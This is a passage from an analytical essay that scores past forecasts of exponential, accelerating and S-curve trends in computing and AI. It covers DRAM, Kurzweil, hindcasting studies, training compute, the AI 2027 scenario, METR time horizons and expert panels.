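Other hardware trends broke without such a warning. Rieber describes several in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The capacity of DRAM memory chips had quadrupled every three years for two decades. It then doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006, and only once from 2006 to 2010. Extrapolating the old trend from 1998 would have predicted a 256-fold increase by 2010, eight times the actual 32-fold increase.

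The price of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat, which no curve fitted to earlier prices could have predicted.

Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, used an industry projection of processor clock speeds from 2001 to 2016. Rieber notes that actual speeds ended up far below it. Kurzweil usually emphasised computations per dollar instead, which were still growing exponentially when clock speeds stalled.

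Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay proposing a double exponential predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second, or 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000. By that measure, the forecast was almost 400 times too high. It was about 24 times too high if we instead use the card's advertised peak for less precise 8-bit operations, 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per second. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found for AI chips, the forecast was 8 to 15 years early.

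His estimate of the brain's computing power may be wrong, but that doesn't affect this score, because he stated how many calculations he expected $1,000 to buy.

### Testing forecasts on dozens of technologies

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. Researchers can avoid this bias by hindcasting. They hide the later part of a record, apply a forecasting rule to the earlier part, and compare its predictions with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting year produces thousands of forecasts without selecting for memorable ones.

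Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik did this in 2013 for 62 technologies. MIT News reports that these ranged from aluminium and beer to computers and solar cells, and that each had at least ten years of consistent data. The two best rules were a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially at a different rate for each technology, and Wright's law, in which costs depend on experience:

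cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units produced so far, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two rules gave similar forecasts because production also tends to grow exponentially. If x doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs fall by about 11 percent a year, the same rate a fitted Moore's law would predict.

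Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up. If cumulative production began to double every year, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall by 20 percent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11 percent. A surge in spending, like the one in AI hardware, could therefore make costs fall faster with no change in how well producers learn.

The study also found that errors grew faster than in proportion to the length of the forecast. In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond explained how this happens, using data on 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost falls by the same average amount every year, plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the typical error of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is approximately:

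error in ln(cost) = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates in long forecasts because the error from a slightly wrong slope grows every year.

If K is 10 percent and the forecaster has five years of data, the typical error is about 12 percent after one year, a factor of 1.4 after five years, 1.7 after ten and 2.7 after twenty. With twenty years of data, the twenty-year error falls to a factor of 1.9. In real data the shocks partly carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched their hindcasts well.

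These studies are the best evidence for extrapolating simple exponentials, but neither tested a hyperbola or a double exponential. They therefore do not show that an exponential does better than an accelerating curve, and the earlier study of six long computing series found that accelerating curves fitted better. The samples also leave out technologies that failed too early to produce a long record, and Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies without a clear trend of improvement.

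### Training compute after 2018

In an influential analysis published in May 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon, though it did not promise that it would continue.

The trend had already begun to slow. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used the most compute of any system on OpenAI's chart, roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the trend from there to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolation was thousands of times too high.

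Slower growth rates gave far better predictions. In 2024 Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and calculated how much compute growth of four or five times a year would have predicted for the two largest models it had estimates for. The table adds OpenAI's rate and the range of rates that someone could have estimated from data available before GPT-3.

| Growth a year from GPT-3 | Prediction for GPT-4 (estimate: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Prediction for Gemini Ultra (estimate: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
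|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (all notable models before GPT-3) | 6 × 10²⁴ (3 times too low) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ (3.4 times too low) |
| 4-fold | 1 × 10²⁵ (2 times too low) | 4 × 10²⁵ (1.25 times too low) |
| 5-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ (1.5 times too high) | 8 × 10²⁵ (1.6 times too high) |
| 7-fold (largest models before GPT-3) | 7 × 10²⁵ (3.4 times too high) | 3 × 10²⁶ (6 times too high) |
| 11.5-fold (OpenAI, 2018) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ (14 times too high) | 1.7 × 10²⁷ (34 times too high) |

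The middle rows are not true forecasts, because the data behind the fourfold and fivefold rates included the models they predict. A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3 and gives a range of threefold to sevenfold, which Epoch AI calls significantly more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with the outcome. For GPT-4, which came less than three years after GPT-3, the upper prediction is more than ten times the lower one.

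The result of an extrapolation also depends on its starting point. AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute as GPT-3, but two and a half years earlier. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at fourfold growth per year would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of almost 20. There are good reasons to treat AlphaGo Zero as an outlier, since it was a Go program that generated its own games, but a forecaster in 2018 would have had to decide that without knowing how much compute later models would use.

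### AI 2027 and shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and progress accelerating sharply. One of the models behind its dates extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a superexponential version, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

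A critic who writes as titotal objected in June 2025 that this assumption largely determines the result. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly when extended backward. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and later replaced the model.

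In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The quantities they could measure had progressed about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, so a milestone predicted for two years after publication would arrive a little over a year late.

This grade is weak evidence for or against the superexponential assumption, because it averages unlike quantities such as test scores and revenue, and because most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027. The time horizon also provides little evidence so far. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour in February 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

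| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours, or 7.6 after correcting task lengths |
| February 2027 | 64 hours | Over 400 hours | – |

Both curves are well within METR's margins of error for the first two dates. By February 2027 they will differ more than sixfold, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Without longer tasks, the time horizon will exceed what METR can measure reliably before anyone can tell which curve was right.

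A plain exponential fitted to the longer record has done worse over this period. Extrapolating METR's original seven-month doubling time gave a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. Within a year, that forecast was 2.5 to 4 times too low, because progress had already sped up in 2024.

### S-curves that turned too early

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 was also too low. A logistic curve that has passed its inflection point can at most double. The newest model in their data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so the curve's ceiling was below about six hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month.

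METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent. Raising the forecast's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about nine hours, still below the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. The forecast has probably failed, but the evidence is a single model, and its estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be below nine hours.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which needs a separate score. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model, with an inflection in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with an inflection in June 2026. They prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then its growth rate falls by about the same amount each time a component passes its inflection, and finally it reaches a plateau.

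The plateau follows from the assumption that no further component will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that continued progress depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and leave open whether one will come. Their two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only later models can test it, and METR's current tasks are too short to measure those models well. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against a plateau, but it was measured on a different scale.

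Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of plateaus that people predicted too early. This is fair to the simple curve but too harsh on the paper as a whole, because Ge and colleagues did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast and called continued exponential growth plausible.

The essay's other examples are real forecasts that made the same mistake. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing, but they continued to grow at about the same pace. The forecasters were right that neither trend could last forever, but they had no good reason to expect either to end so soon.

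Trends do eventually plateau. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the air speed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer who knew the limits of those engines could have predicted this, much as Moore predicted the slowdown in chips.

The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend that is a years old has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting another s years, its median remaining life is a years. If the AI trend started in 2019, it is seven years old and, by this formula, has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years.

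That result depends on which change started the trend. If the trend began with the faster progress of 2024, it is about two and a half years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 44 percent. The change could also be an acceleration. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, but his rule does not favor acceleration over a plateau.

### Expert panels

People who forecast AI without an explicit curve have often underestimated its progress too. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

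The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it ran in 2022, which asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI specialists gave a median date of 2030, and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, gave 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about five years before the specialists' date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

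Both of these underestimates come from mathematics, where computers can check answers and progress has been unusually fast, so they don't show that experts always underestimate AI. Experts have also greatly overestimated it. In 1965, Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

### The record as a whole

The table brings the scores together. Each length runs from the starting point of the calculation.

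| Forecast | Curve | Length | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, for 1980 | Hyperbola | 20 years | 1.1 times too low |
| World population, for 2010 | Hyperbola | 50 years | 1.6 times too high |
| World population, for mid-2026 | Hyperbola | 66 years | 58 times too high |
| Moore, 1965 | Exponential | 10 years | 2 times too high |
| Moore, 1975 | Slower exponential | 22 years | 1.4 times too high |
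| DRAM trend from 1998 | Exponential | 12 years | 8 times too high |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Double exponential | 22 years | 24 to 400 times too high |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, for GPT-4 | Exponential | 5 years | Thousands of times too high |
| Rates known before GPT-3, for GPT-4 | Exponential | 3 years | From 3 times too low to 3.4 times too high |
| METR's seven-month doubling time | Exponential | 1 year | 2.5 to 4 times too low |
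| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Accelerating | 9 months | Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace |
| Ge and colleagues, simple version | S-curve | 3 months | Probably 1.3 to 2 times too low |
| Ge and colleagues, two-part version | Product of two S-curves | – | Too early to score |
| Forecasters on MATH | None | 1 year | Score 4 times too low; about 3 years late |
| Experts on the Olympiad gold medal | None | 3 years | 5 to 10 years late |

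Simple exponentials did best over about 10 to 20 years when they were based on a long record or, like Moore's 1975 revision, on a physical reason. They did badly when forecasters fitted them to a short burst of growth, as with OpenAI's 2018 trend. Such errors are larger when growth is fast. Mistaking 11-fold annual growth for fourfold, or the reverse, puts a forecast off by almost threefold after one year and more than a hundredfold after five.

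The accelerating curves that have failed so far were accurate, or at least plausible, for years beforehand. World population stayed within about 11 percent of the hyperbola until the mid-1990s, and then the error grew very quickly. The population growth rate had departed from the curve well over a decade before the total did. Tests of superexponential AI forecasts should therefore track the doubling time as well as the level.

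Forecasts that predict a plateau too early have less extreme errors, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by an infinite factor. These errors also tend to recur, because a forecaster can wrongly predict every year that growth will level off the next, as happened with the solar forecasts, while a forecast that reaches infinity at a fixed date can fail only once.

This list is biased toward memorable forecasts. The population forecast is famous partly because its date is a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, while few people remember the United Nations projection that was almost exactly right for 1980. Only two accelerating forecasts, for population and computing, have run for decades. Both failed, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail. The hindcasting studies avoid the bias toward memorable forecasts, but none of the technologies they cover could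 do the research needed to improve itself. They measure how well exponentials predict ordinary technology, and an intelligence explosion would be an exception.
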